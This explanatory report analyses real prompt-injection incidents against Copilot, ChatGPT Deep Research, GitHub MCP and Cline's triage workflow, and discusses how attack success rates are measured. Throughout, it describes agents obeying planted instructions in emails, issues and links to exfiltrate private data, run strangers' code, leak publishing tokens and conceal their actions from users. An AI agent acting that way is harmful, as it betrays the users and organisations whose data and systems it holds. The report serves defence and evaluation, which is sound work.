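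### Disclosure, and whether EchoLeak was the first

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had started work on a fix by April and deployed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. The advisory and the research came out on 11 June. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The flaw's score in the US National Vulnerability Database is 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

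EchoLeak is an unusually well-documented case of one email getting past several working defences in a major product. Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in production use. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products, and Zenity traces the use of images to carry data out to a demonstration that Johann Rehberger gave against a Bing assistant in June 2023. "Weaponized" is also a strong word for a flaw that researchers found and the vendor fixed before any known attack.

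### SearchLeak and what recurred

A year later, Varonis, the company behind RovoBlast, found another way to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. As in RovoBlast, the attacker put the instructions in a link. When an employee clicked it, Copilot ran the attacker's text as a request, searched the mailbox and put what it found in an image address.

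SearchLeak therefore required the user to click a link, while EchoLeak did not. An attacker could send the link by email or through a chat application, and the attack did not depend on Copilot retrieving a stranger's message. The two attacks were more alike in how they sent the data out.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| How the instructions reached Copilot | In an outsider's email, through retrieval | In a link to a genuine Microsoft site |
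| What the employee had to do | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Click the link |
| Check on the answer | Missed some links and images | Took effect after the browser had requested the image |
| Allowed domains | An approved Microsoft service passed the data on | A different approved Microsoft service passed the data on |
| Microsoft's severity score | 9.3 | 6.5 |

The allowlist failed in almost the same way both times. Each time, Microsoft had approved one of its own services because it trusted the service, but overlooked that outsiders could use it to reach sites that were not on the list. Taler advises companies to review their allowlists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. If Microsoft had checked every part of Copilot for this weakness after EchoLeak, it might have found the route that SearchLeak used.

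Taler lists salary information and acquisition plans among the material at risk, because Copilot could search anything the employee could open. In his example, the attack took the title of a single email. A title that contains a sign-in code is enough to do serious damage, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes.

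The usual advice about suspicious links would have helped only a little, because the link led to a real Microsoft address that link filters were unlikely to flag. Taler suggests that users watch for long, encoded links to Microsoft 365, but these are so common in office work that few people will examine each one. Having Copilot index fewer files and mailboxes would limit the loss whatever the link looked like.

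Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and assigned it a CVE number on 4 June 2026. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* rates the flaw critical despite its medium severity score and records no exploitation. The Next Web attributes the lower score to the attack needing a user to click.

The Next Web also says there were three Copilot disclosures in six months, each defeating the protections added after the one before, but by its own dates EchoLeak became public a year before SearchLeak. The other attack, Reprompt, was against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. These accounts don't show that SearchLeak defeated the specific changes Microsoft made after EchoLeak.

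Better evidence supports the simpler claim that flaws of this general kind kept appearing in Microsoft's assistants. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists another information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from March 2026, again classed as command injection. According to *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026), Microsoft finished fixing another one-click flaw, this one in Copilot Personal, in August. Varonis had reported it the previous December.

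### ShadowLeak and data that leaves from OpenAI's servers

EchoLeak and SearchLeak relied on the employee's browser or application to request an image. *ShadowLeak*, from the security company Radware, showed that ChatGPT could leak an inbox without involving the user's device. It concerns Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail and let it browse the web at the same time, which gives it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

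Radware's test mailbox held a personnel email with an employee's name and address, and a second email with planted instructions. The user asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a personnel matter. The agent read both messages, then put the employee's details into a web address on the researchers' server and opened it. It did not ask for confirmation, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

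Radware's early emails failed because the agent detected that the request was malicious, and later versions worked only some of the time. The researchers kept revising the email until it worked in every repeated test, though they do not say how many tests they ran. A company that tried one crude email against its own assistant and saw it refuse would learn very little about whether the assistant could resist an attacker who kept revising the email.

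In EchoLeak, the request for the image started on equipment or software that the victim's employer might control, but in ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request, so it never crossed the employer's network. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes Radware's researchers as calling such attacks "nearly impossible to detect" for a business customer. That is fair for the outgoing data, but the planted email would still be in the mailbox unless someone had deleted it. An investigator with a reason to look could therefore find how the attack began, though perhaps not what data it took.

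A customer can decide which accounts employees may connect to ChatGPT and can strip hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but it cannot fix this kind of leak by tightening its own firewall or browser settings. Radware considers stripping hidden text useful but insufficient, and prefers continuous monitoring of whether an agent's actions match what the user asked for. When it published the report, Radware was recruiting customers to try its own product for protecting agents.

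Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd. OpenAI fixed it by early August without telling the researchers, and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw.

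### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted how ChatGPT handles web addresses to stop planted text from using them to send data out. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a second attack that bypassed this restriction. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd reproduced it on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

An allowlist of approved sites would have been stricter than the rule OpenAI chose. It would suit an assistant that only looks up a company's own records, but a research agent has to open pages that nobody could have listed in advance. OpenAI could instead keep ChatGPT from browsing freely in any session in which it has read private mail. A user who wanted a report drawing on both private mail and the open web would then have to do part of the work by hand.

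Radware also demonstrated two effects that Greshake and colleagues had produced with imitation tools in 2023. Planted instructions entered ChatGPT's long-term memory and continued to affect later conversations, and an attack could spread from one mailbox to others. According to the technical report, the lasting change to memory began with a file that the user shared with ChatGPT. The attack spread because ChatGPT passed addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which then sent the new emails. In the 2023 test, the application itself had forwarded the planted message. Radware's announcement of the research (2026) suggests a somewhat different process for both effects, saying that a single malicious email could start a worm-like campaign.

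A Radware vice-president also says in the announcement that attackers are "already exploiting" companies' inability to see what their agents do, but the announcement names no victim or attack. Radware's legal notice at the end lists that sentence as an example of a forward-looking statement, so the quote is weak evidence that criminals were using the method in January 2026.

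## Public issue trackers and automated triage in software projects

A public code project depends on text from strangers. On GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, anyone with an account can open an issue (a public note that reports a bug or requests a feature) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Many maintainers now have an agent triage, or sort, new issues as they arrive.

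The agent that triages issues often runs in GitHub Actions, the system that also tests the project's code and publishes new versions. Maintainers define each automated job, or workflow, in the project's own files, and a workflow that publishes software needs a token to do so. If an agent running close to publishing tokens obeys a stranger, it can let the stranger alter the next version for everyone who installs it, a risk beyond the leak of customers' records that a help-desk agent could cause.

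### A public issue that exposed private repositories

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak of this kind in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025. Its researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one, which held a simple Pac-Man game. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected through GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted instructions, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

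Claude acted with the owner's permissions, as it had with the engineer's in Cato's test. By default, the Claude desktop application asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner could have refused them. But Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Invariant Labs says the attack affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model, but it reports experiments only with Claude and gives no success rate. It bases the broader claim on the design. The server carried out requests from an authorised user's software, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. The company recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product enforces. That would have stopped this leak, but it would inconvenience developers whose work spans several repositories.

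In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a protection to the server that scans tool calls to public repositories and blocks any that contain an exposed credential. The scan would not catch other private information, such as salaries. In December, GitHub began removing invisible text from issues and pull requests by default, but this does not remove visible instructions. It also introduced an optional "Lockdown mode" that hides public content written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code.

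Lockdown mode would have kept Invariant Labs' issue away from Claude. GitHub's documentation presents the mode as protection for automated work such as triage, but an agent cannot triage strangers' bug reports if it never sees them. The mode also needed a fix because, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials when several people shared one server.

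### Aikido's survey of automated workflows

In Invariant Labs' test, the owner had to ask about the issues, but a triage workflow can start as soon as a stranger opens one. In late 2025, Daelman, a researcher at the security company Aikido, reported in *PromptPwnd* that real projects already used this pattern.

Aikido looked for workflows that put outsiders' text into an agent's prompt and also gave the agent a powerful token and tools to run commands or edit the project. It tested the attack in a private environment without real tokens and notified the affected vendors.

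Daelman gives the most detail about Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The triage workflow there had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. In a private copy with test credentials, a planted issue led the agent to write its secrets into the text of the issue, using the same editing tool it needed for triage. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

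Anthropic and OpenAI also supply actions, ready-made components that run their agents inside a workflow. By default, both run only when someone with write permission triggers them. A maintainer can open them to everyone, which Daelman calls "extremely dangerous" in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's action becomes vulnerable only if the maintainer also weakens a second setting. These settings are in the project's own files, which a stranger cannot change. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* describes them as commands that override the defaults, which could suggest that an attacker can issue them. CyberScoop asked OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub for comment and printed no reply.

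Aikido's only figure for the extent of the problem is "at least 5 Fortune 500 companies". It does not name the companies, count the affected projects or state how many workflows it examined. Some of the workflows it found could be triggered only by a project's collaborators. The survey therefore shows that important projects had the weakness, but not how common it was.

### How common the weakness is

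Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, built a program that traces whether an outsider's text can reach a model and then influence what the workflow does. They ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519, and after checking each by hand they judged 496 exploitable, just under 4% of all the workflows tested. In 86.5% of the exploitable workflows, the outsider's text could enter through the title or body of an issue.

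The researchers judged whether workflows were exploitable by reading the workflow files, and they acknowledge that repository policies or missing secrets might block some attacks in practice. The harm also varies. Most of the 496 workflows could change something on GitHub, but those changes include adding a label or posting a comment.

Figures from Wang and colleagues suggest that default settings matter a great deal. Anthropic's main action appeared in 5,212 of the workflows they studied but accounted for only 13 of the exploitable ones. GitHub's AI Inference, which has no built-in control over who may trigger it, appeared in 795 and accounted for 393. Projects may use the two actions for different jobs, which could explain part of the gap. But maintainers also rarely added their own checks. Of 881 workflows where outsiders' text could have reached something sensitive, 335 had an effective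 guard built into the action, and only 56 had one that the maintainers had written.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked running workflows instead of reading files. They tried eleven attack scenarios in temporary GitHub repositories. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline each failed at least one serious scenario. In the most damaging ones, a stranger's pull request included a file of the kind that agents load as project guidance. The agent took instructions from that file while reviewing the pull request, before any maintainer had accepted the change.

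The researchers had changed the trigger of Google's workflow to make its secrets available to outsiders' pull requests, so that result applies only to projects configured the same way. All the tests also assumed that runs started without a maintainer's approval. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval would prevent every attack they tried, though the outsider's contribution would then get no automatic review. By September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action.

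### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. Developers use it as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, Cline CLI, which they install from the public package registry npm. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude triaged every new issue. They allowed any GitHub user to trigger the workflow and gave Claude a tool that could run commands.

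Within days, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in an issue's title could make Claude run a stranger's code, a flaw he later described in *Clinejection*. Claude did so in every test Khan ran on a copy of the repository, though he does not say how many he ran.

The triage workflow had few permissions. It could read the code and write to issues, and the only secret it could access directly was the key for using Claude. But it shared a cache of reusable files with the workflow that published a test version of Cline each night. Code running in the triage workflow could replace files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would then load them while it held the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary users install. A reviewer who listed only the triage agent's permissions would have missed this route to the tokens, much as a reviewer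 at ServiceNow could have missed the second agent.

### From private report to unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) confirms that date and the dates of the flaw's introduction, its publication and the unauthorised release. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Zenity's Michael Bargury added an important event from public archives of GitHub activity.

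| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, then messages the chief executive, and gets no reply |
| 28 January | A stranger opens an issue containing planted instructions in Cline's real repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflow fails in suspicious ways |
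| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | Cline confirms the flaw to Khan, who passes on an anonymous claim that Cline's npm and OpenVSX credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has replaced every publishing token |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline CLI, 2.3.0 |
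| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, then marks 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later |

The archives record the stranger's issue in universal time, so it was still the evening of 27 January in the United States. The date of Cline's advisory is less clear. Cline told Khan on 17 February that it had published one, but the copy in the OSV vulnerability database, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), is dated 19 February. Bargury dates the advisory to about six hours before the release it describes, which must be a mistake.

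Version 2.3.0 of Cline differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added instruction that installed the AI agent OpenClaw. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads. His company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared.

Cline's advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, since it can run commands and keep a background service running. But a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that this installation neither set up nor started that service. The low rating is fair for the software that reached users, but it understates the intruder's access, because the same token could have published a program that stole passwords.

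### Whether the release used the reported flaw

Nobody could have used the triage workflow on 17 February, because Cline had removed it eight days earlier. Publishing version 2.3.0 required only a working npm token, so whether the release is connected to Khan's report depends on how the publisher got the token.

The circumstantial evidence is strong. The instructions in the 28 January issue closely followed Khan's tests. The nightly workflow, which held the tokens, began failing three days later, and Khan recognised traces of a tool he had published for this kind of attack. The anonymous sender then claimed to have the npm credentials, a week before someone used them. Rizwan also attributes the release to the flaw and calls the npm token "exposed".

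No published evidence shows the token leaving the nightly workflow or links the account that opened the January issue to the person who published the release in February. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the method of theft "has not been publicly confirmed", and Cline's advisory does not explain it. Khan writes only that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw. The Hacker News goes beyond this evidence in stating that the attack Khan described is exactly what happened. The release very probably depended on the reported flaw, but a second thief or another source for the token remains possible.

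Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug bounty hunter making a point, partly because the same account had just been testing a repository that the software company New Relic had opened to such researchers. Even if he is right, this was an incident rather than an exercise, because Cline had not agreed to a test and the altered program reached real users.

### Twenty-seven days of silence and the wrong token

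The stranger planted the issue 27 days after Khan's private report and 12 days before his public post, so the post cannot have caused the theft. Once Cline acted, it removed the workflow in half an hour, so a reply in the first week would very probably have prevented the theft. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

Khan may have unintentionally helped the intruder by testing the flaw in a public copy of the repository. Anyone could see his planted issues there from 2 January, and Bargury concludes that the intruder probably found them that way. A public test can reveal a flaw even if the report about it is confidential. Aikido avoided this risk by testing in a private copy.

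Cline had a private reporting channel and a security address, but nobody acted on the reports sent there. Many projects have no private channel at all. Of the 187 previously unknown cases that Wang and colleagues prioritized, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a flaw. The researchers sent formal reports for the other 85 and had received 26 replies by the time of writing. They could not tell whether anyone was working on a fix in the cases that got no reply. Disclosure deadlines address how long researchers should wait in such cases before publishing.

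Cline's second failure came during the repair, when its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. The anonymous claim of 10 February gave them a specific reason to look again, and the next day they told Khan that the old tokens no longer worked. Trying the old token would have shown whether npm still accepted it. Cline now requires a check against the credential itself.

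According to Likhith, Cline's earlier releases already used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a new version from an identified workflow without a long-lived token. This gave no protection while npm also accepted the leftover token. Cline has since made trusted publishing the only way to publish.

On 9 February, Cline correctly replaced the tokens for its editor extension, which it says has passed 5 million installs. The anonymous sender had claimed to hold a working credential for OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces that distribute the extension. Cline's audit found no unauthorised version on either marketplace.

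## How success rates are measured

Researchers seldom say how many attempts a published attack took. One success proves that a flaw exists, which is enough for the vendor to start on a fix, but it does not show how often the attack works. The email in a demonstration may have been the first one sent or the five-hundredth, and a company deciding whether to keep its assistant running would want to know which. One success also cannot show whether a partial fix helped. If a vendor cuts the success rate from one attempt in two to one in fifty, a patient researcher will still produce a working demonstration.

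### What to settle before counting

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the planted instruction achieves the goal set for the test. If testers submit 200 support tickets containing planted instructions and a customer's reference number reaches an outsider's mailbox four times, the rate is 2%. Testers have to settle the goal, the number of attempts, what the attacker knows, and whether the attacker may adapt before the test begins.

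A looser goal raises the success rate. Suppose the assistant also opened Mrs Hale's account in response to another 26 tickets but sent nothing out. Counting those as successes would raise the rate from 2% to 15%. Both figures are useful, but testers who choose between them after seeing the results can pick the one that suits their client. The number of attempts should also be set in advance, because a team that stops at its first success will tend to report a higher rate than one that completes a planned total. The attacker's knowledge matters too, since a stranger who sees only the help desk's replies has much less to work with than a tester who can read every tool call.

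Whether the attacker can adapt probably affects the measured success rate most. A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees how an attempt failed and changes the next one. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study of twelve defences against injection and jailbreaking, most with attack success rates originally reported as near zero. Adaptive attackers beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. A developer can train a model to resist a well-known list of attacks without making it much harder for a person to fool.

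Published attack success rates also differ in what they count. Some researchers divide successful attempts by total attempts. Others report the share of scenarios broken, where a scenario is a particular combination of a user's request and an attacker's goal, and is broken if any attempt at it succeeds. This share can only rise as attempts accumulate, so it means little without the number of attempts.

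### What 100 attempts can show

Suppose each ticket independently has a 1% chance of working. The probability that 100 tickets all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 300 titckets, it rises to about 95%. Because a stranger can easily submit more tickets, a defense that lets 1% of attacks through is weak protection for a public form.

Now suppose Northmere's testers submit 100 tickets and none works. They have not shown that the rate is zero, because even a 1% rate would produce 100 straight failures 37% of the time. What they can do is work out how high the rate could be without making their result very surprising. The usual standard is the rate p at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

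(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If 100 attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer as the exact formula and is easier to remember. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, which is more than they could make by hand in most commissioned tests.

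### Why real attempts are not independent

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, show how misleading it can be to assume that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of strong attacks on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The last column shows the success rates that independent attempts would have produced from the same starting rate.

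| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many scenarios repeated attempts will break, because some scenarios may be more vulnerable than others. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, 100 attempts at each will break about 63% of them. If each attempt has a 10% chance in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each will break only about 10% of them.

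Attackers can raise their success rate by learning from failed attempts. Radware's ShadowLeak emails failed at first, but the researchers revised them until they worked every time. Extrapolating from the success rate of the first few emails would have badly underestimated the danger.

The upper bound for zero successes also assumes that the attempts are independent. If Northmere's 100 tickets are light rewordings of one idea, the testers have learned a lot about that idea but almost nothing about the others a stranger might try. They should spread their attempts over different approaches and employee requests, and report how the success rate grew with the number of attempts.

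### Google's automated test of Gemini

Google automated its prompt injection test for the Gemini models because finding weaknesses by hand is slow and models change quickly (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an imitation assistant can read and send email. The assistant's invented conversation history includes private information, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the attacker's address, and fails if it only summarises the email.

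Programs write the attack emails and improve them by trial and error. Two of Google's three search methods use a score that measures how close the assistant came to obeying. An outsider would not have this score, and the third method uses only the assistant's text output. Google then tests each finished email on many conversation histories that the attacking program did not use. This guards against emails that work only because they were fitted to one conversation.

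Google's description gives no success rate. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the company as saying that automated testing had helped "significantly increase" Gemini 2.5's protection against indirect injection, but this claim is hard to assess without numbers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the wider evaluation programme. The Hacker News (2025) reports Google's warning that adaptive attacks can make baseline defences ineffective.

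Google has since published figures in its safety report for Gemini 4, which Damianakis and Psounis cite. In a set of scenarios where the model used tools, an adaptive attacker beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of them within 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to a single family of techniques, it succeeded in 64% of the same scenarios. An attacker with more options ought to do at least as well, so the broader search must have missed some working attacks, and the 40% figure understates how exposed the model was.

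### The LLMail-Inject challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to find prompt injection attacks against a simulated email assistant. Researchers at Microsoft and several other institutions ran the contest in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

A participant sent an email to a fictional employee, whose assistant then carried out a fixed request. The assistant always read the email on the two easier levels, but on the other two a search had to retrieve it first, as with EchoLeak. The email then had to pass the defences and make the assistant call its email tool with exactly the right recipient and content. On the hardest level, the content had to include a profit forecast from another message in the mailbox.

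The organisers combined four levels, five defensive set-ups and two models into 40 separate contests. They told participants how the defences worked but did not show them the assistant's answers. Participants learned only which of the required steps each email had passed. A real outsider would seldom get even that much feedback, although Zenity's attacker got more because the Copilot Studio agent sent replies.

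The participants wrote 208,095 distinct emails. About 29,000 made the assistant call the tool correctly, and about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. Counting every correct tool call as a success would have made the number of successful emails roughly ten times as high.

The defences differed widely in effectiveness. Classifiers that examined the text caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks, partly because many looked like ordinary business email. A language model instructed to judge each message caught 99.4%, and participants needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it. For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so both sides had adapted.

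Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on other models. On earlier benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, but 32% of these did. The success rate was 47% against GPT-5 mini and 58% against GPT-4o. The earlier benchmarks typically held between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from a few templates, and SecAlign had apparently become good at resisting that kind of text. All three models are now old, so the individual rates matter less than the gap between SecAlign's results on the two kinds of test.

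### The 2026 public competition

LLMail-Inject covered one type of assistant with one or two goals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a broader competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used business or household tools, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operated a screen and mouse. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models whose names the organisers hid.

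Participants had more information than an outsider submitting text through a web form would have. They saw the whole conversation before the agent's turn and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also placed the participants' text where the agent would read it. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide what it had done, so that its final answer looked normal to the user.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents with business or household tools, the closest match to a help-desk assistant, and in 2.5% of attempts against coding agents.

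These figures depend heavily on how attacks are counted. Participants could try an attack and see the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. Requiring concealment also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, because only about half of those attempts also met the concealment standard for the final answer. The official rate therefore excludes harmful actions that the assistant failed to conceal, though these may matter almost as much to a company whose records were leaked.

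The success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are too low to be an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, though the paper describes them that way because the participants knew so much. The rates average over everyone who took part, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert would do better than the average, and an attacker with several turns could do better still.

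The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testers therefore learn very little when a stronger model resists attacks developed on a cheap one. Many attacks also failed when repeated against the model they had beaten, which is another reason to try each one more than once.

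### How automated attackers search

An automated attacker is a program, usually a language model, that writes an instruction and plants it in the test scenario. The agent runs, a checker reports whether the agent reached the forbidden goal, and the attacker uses the result to write the next version. Automated attackers differ mainly in what they carry over from one target to another.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name that learned to attack other models by practising against them. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a genuine failure and the defending models for resisting while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6, but it keeps GPT-Red inside the company.

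In a copy of Gray Swan's competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each made. If the human figure comes from the original competition, the comparison may overstate GPT-Red's advantage, because Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 partway through and participants had less time to attack it.

A test on a working system is more persuasive. OpenAI had an AI agent running a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three goals OpenAI had set: it got an expensive item marked down to $0.50, had the agent order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled a customer's order.

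Training such an attacker takes a lot of computing power, and trained attackers often do poorly against models they weren't trained against. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a system that needs less computing power. It records what worked in a library and consults the library when it attacks a new target. With about ten attempts per scenario, PIMiner broke nine of 21 test scenarios (42.9%) on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Gray Swan's competition, only 1.0% of participants' attempts on that model had succeeded. Much of the difference arises because PIMiner's rate counts scenarios, while the competition's counts individual attempts.

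Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to find a variety of attacks. It tries each of the 132 ways to construct an injection in a published catalogue and reworks the failures with advice from a second model. Alongside the success rate, they report coverage, the share of catalogued techniques that succeeded at least once. Against Qwen3.6-35B, a freely available model, AutoPI's broad search broke 42.9% of scenarios using 31 of the catalogue's 34 main techniques. A rival attacker trained in advance broke 84.1% but used only 21 of the techniques. A developer who fixed only what the rival found would still be vulnerable to several others.

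Damianakis and Psounis also attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model than those in the two public contests. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios with up to 529 attempts at each. The best rivals broke 5, and a single standard attack that came with the benchmark broke 4. The paper's abstract presents this as a success rate "between 20% and 50% higher" than rival attackers. The percentages are correct, but the difference is only one or two scenarios, far too few to rank the attackers. The more useful result is that four different attackers, with many attempts each, rarely succeeded.

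### What automation adds and what it misses

Programs can make the 3,000 or so attempts needed to bring an upper bound on the success rate down to 0.1%, and can repeat them every time a developer changes the model. They also produce enough examples for training, which a team of people could not. But they tend to repeat similar attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender. They also cite a comparison of two searches. The one that stuck to proven attacks succeeded more often (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct weaknesses, while the more exploratory one found 81.

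Most of these programs also start from a fixed attack route. The benchmark specifies where the planted text goes and what counts as success, and AutoPI changes only the wording. It could not have found the expired domain on Salesforce's allowlist or the shared cache that led to Cline's publishing tokens, which people found by examining how the systems fitted together. Google still uses human red teams to look for new kinds of attack on Gemini in its office products.

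If the checker records only whether the attacker's goal was reached, it can't distinguish an agent that ignored the planted text from one that obeyed it but made a mistake with the tool. A model that uses tools badly can therefore look secure. To separate the two cases, testers can first ask the agent openly to carry out the attacker's task. Damianakis and Psounis did this 50 times for each scenario with Qwen3.6-35B and treated the scenarios it completed at least once as a rough upper limit on any attacker's score.

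*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for planted instructions that are already in an agent's data. The system generates ordinary requests of the kind an employee might make, monitors which documents and tools the agent uses, and traces any planted instruction to its source. It then temporarily blocks that source and searches for others. This tests the storage and retrieval steps of the attack, which most success rates leave out.

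### Results for current models

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. In July 2026, Anthropic included prompt injection results in its card for Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the comparison with other models. The test used Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection and measured how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

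| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. This is a substantial improvement on earlier Claude models, but the test may be easier than it appears. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's competition. If Anthropic did so here, nobody adapted the attacks to Opus 5. Gray Swan also gave each developer the competition attacks that had beaten that developer's models, to help make them more robust. This may have helped later models on a benchmark drawn from the same competition.

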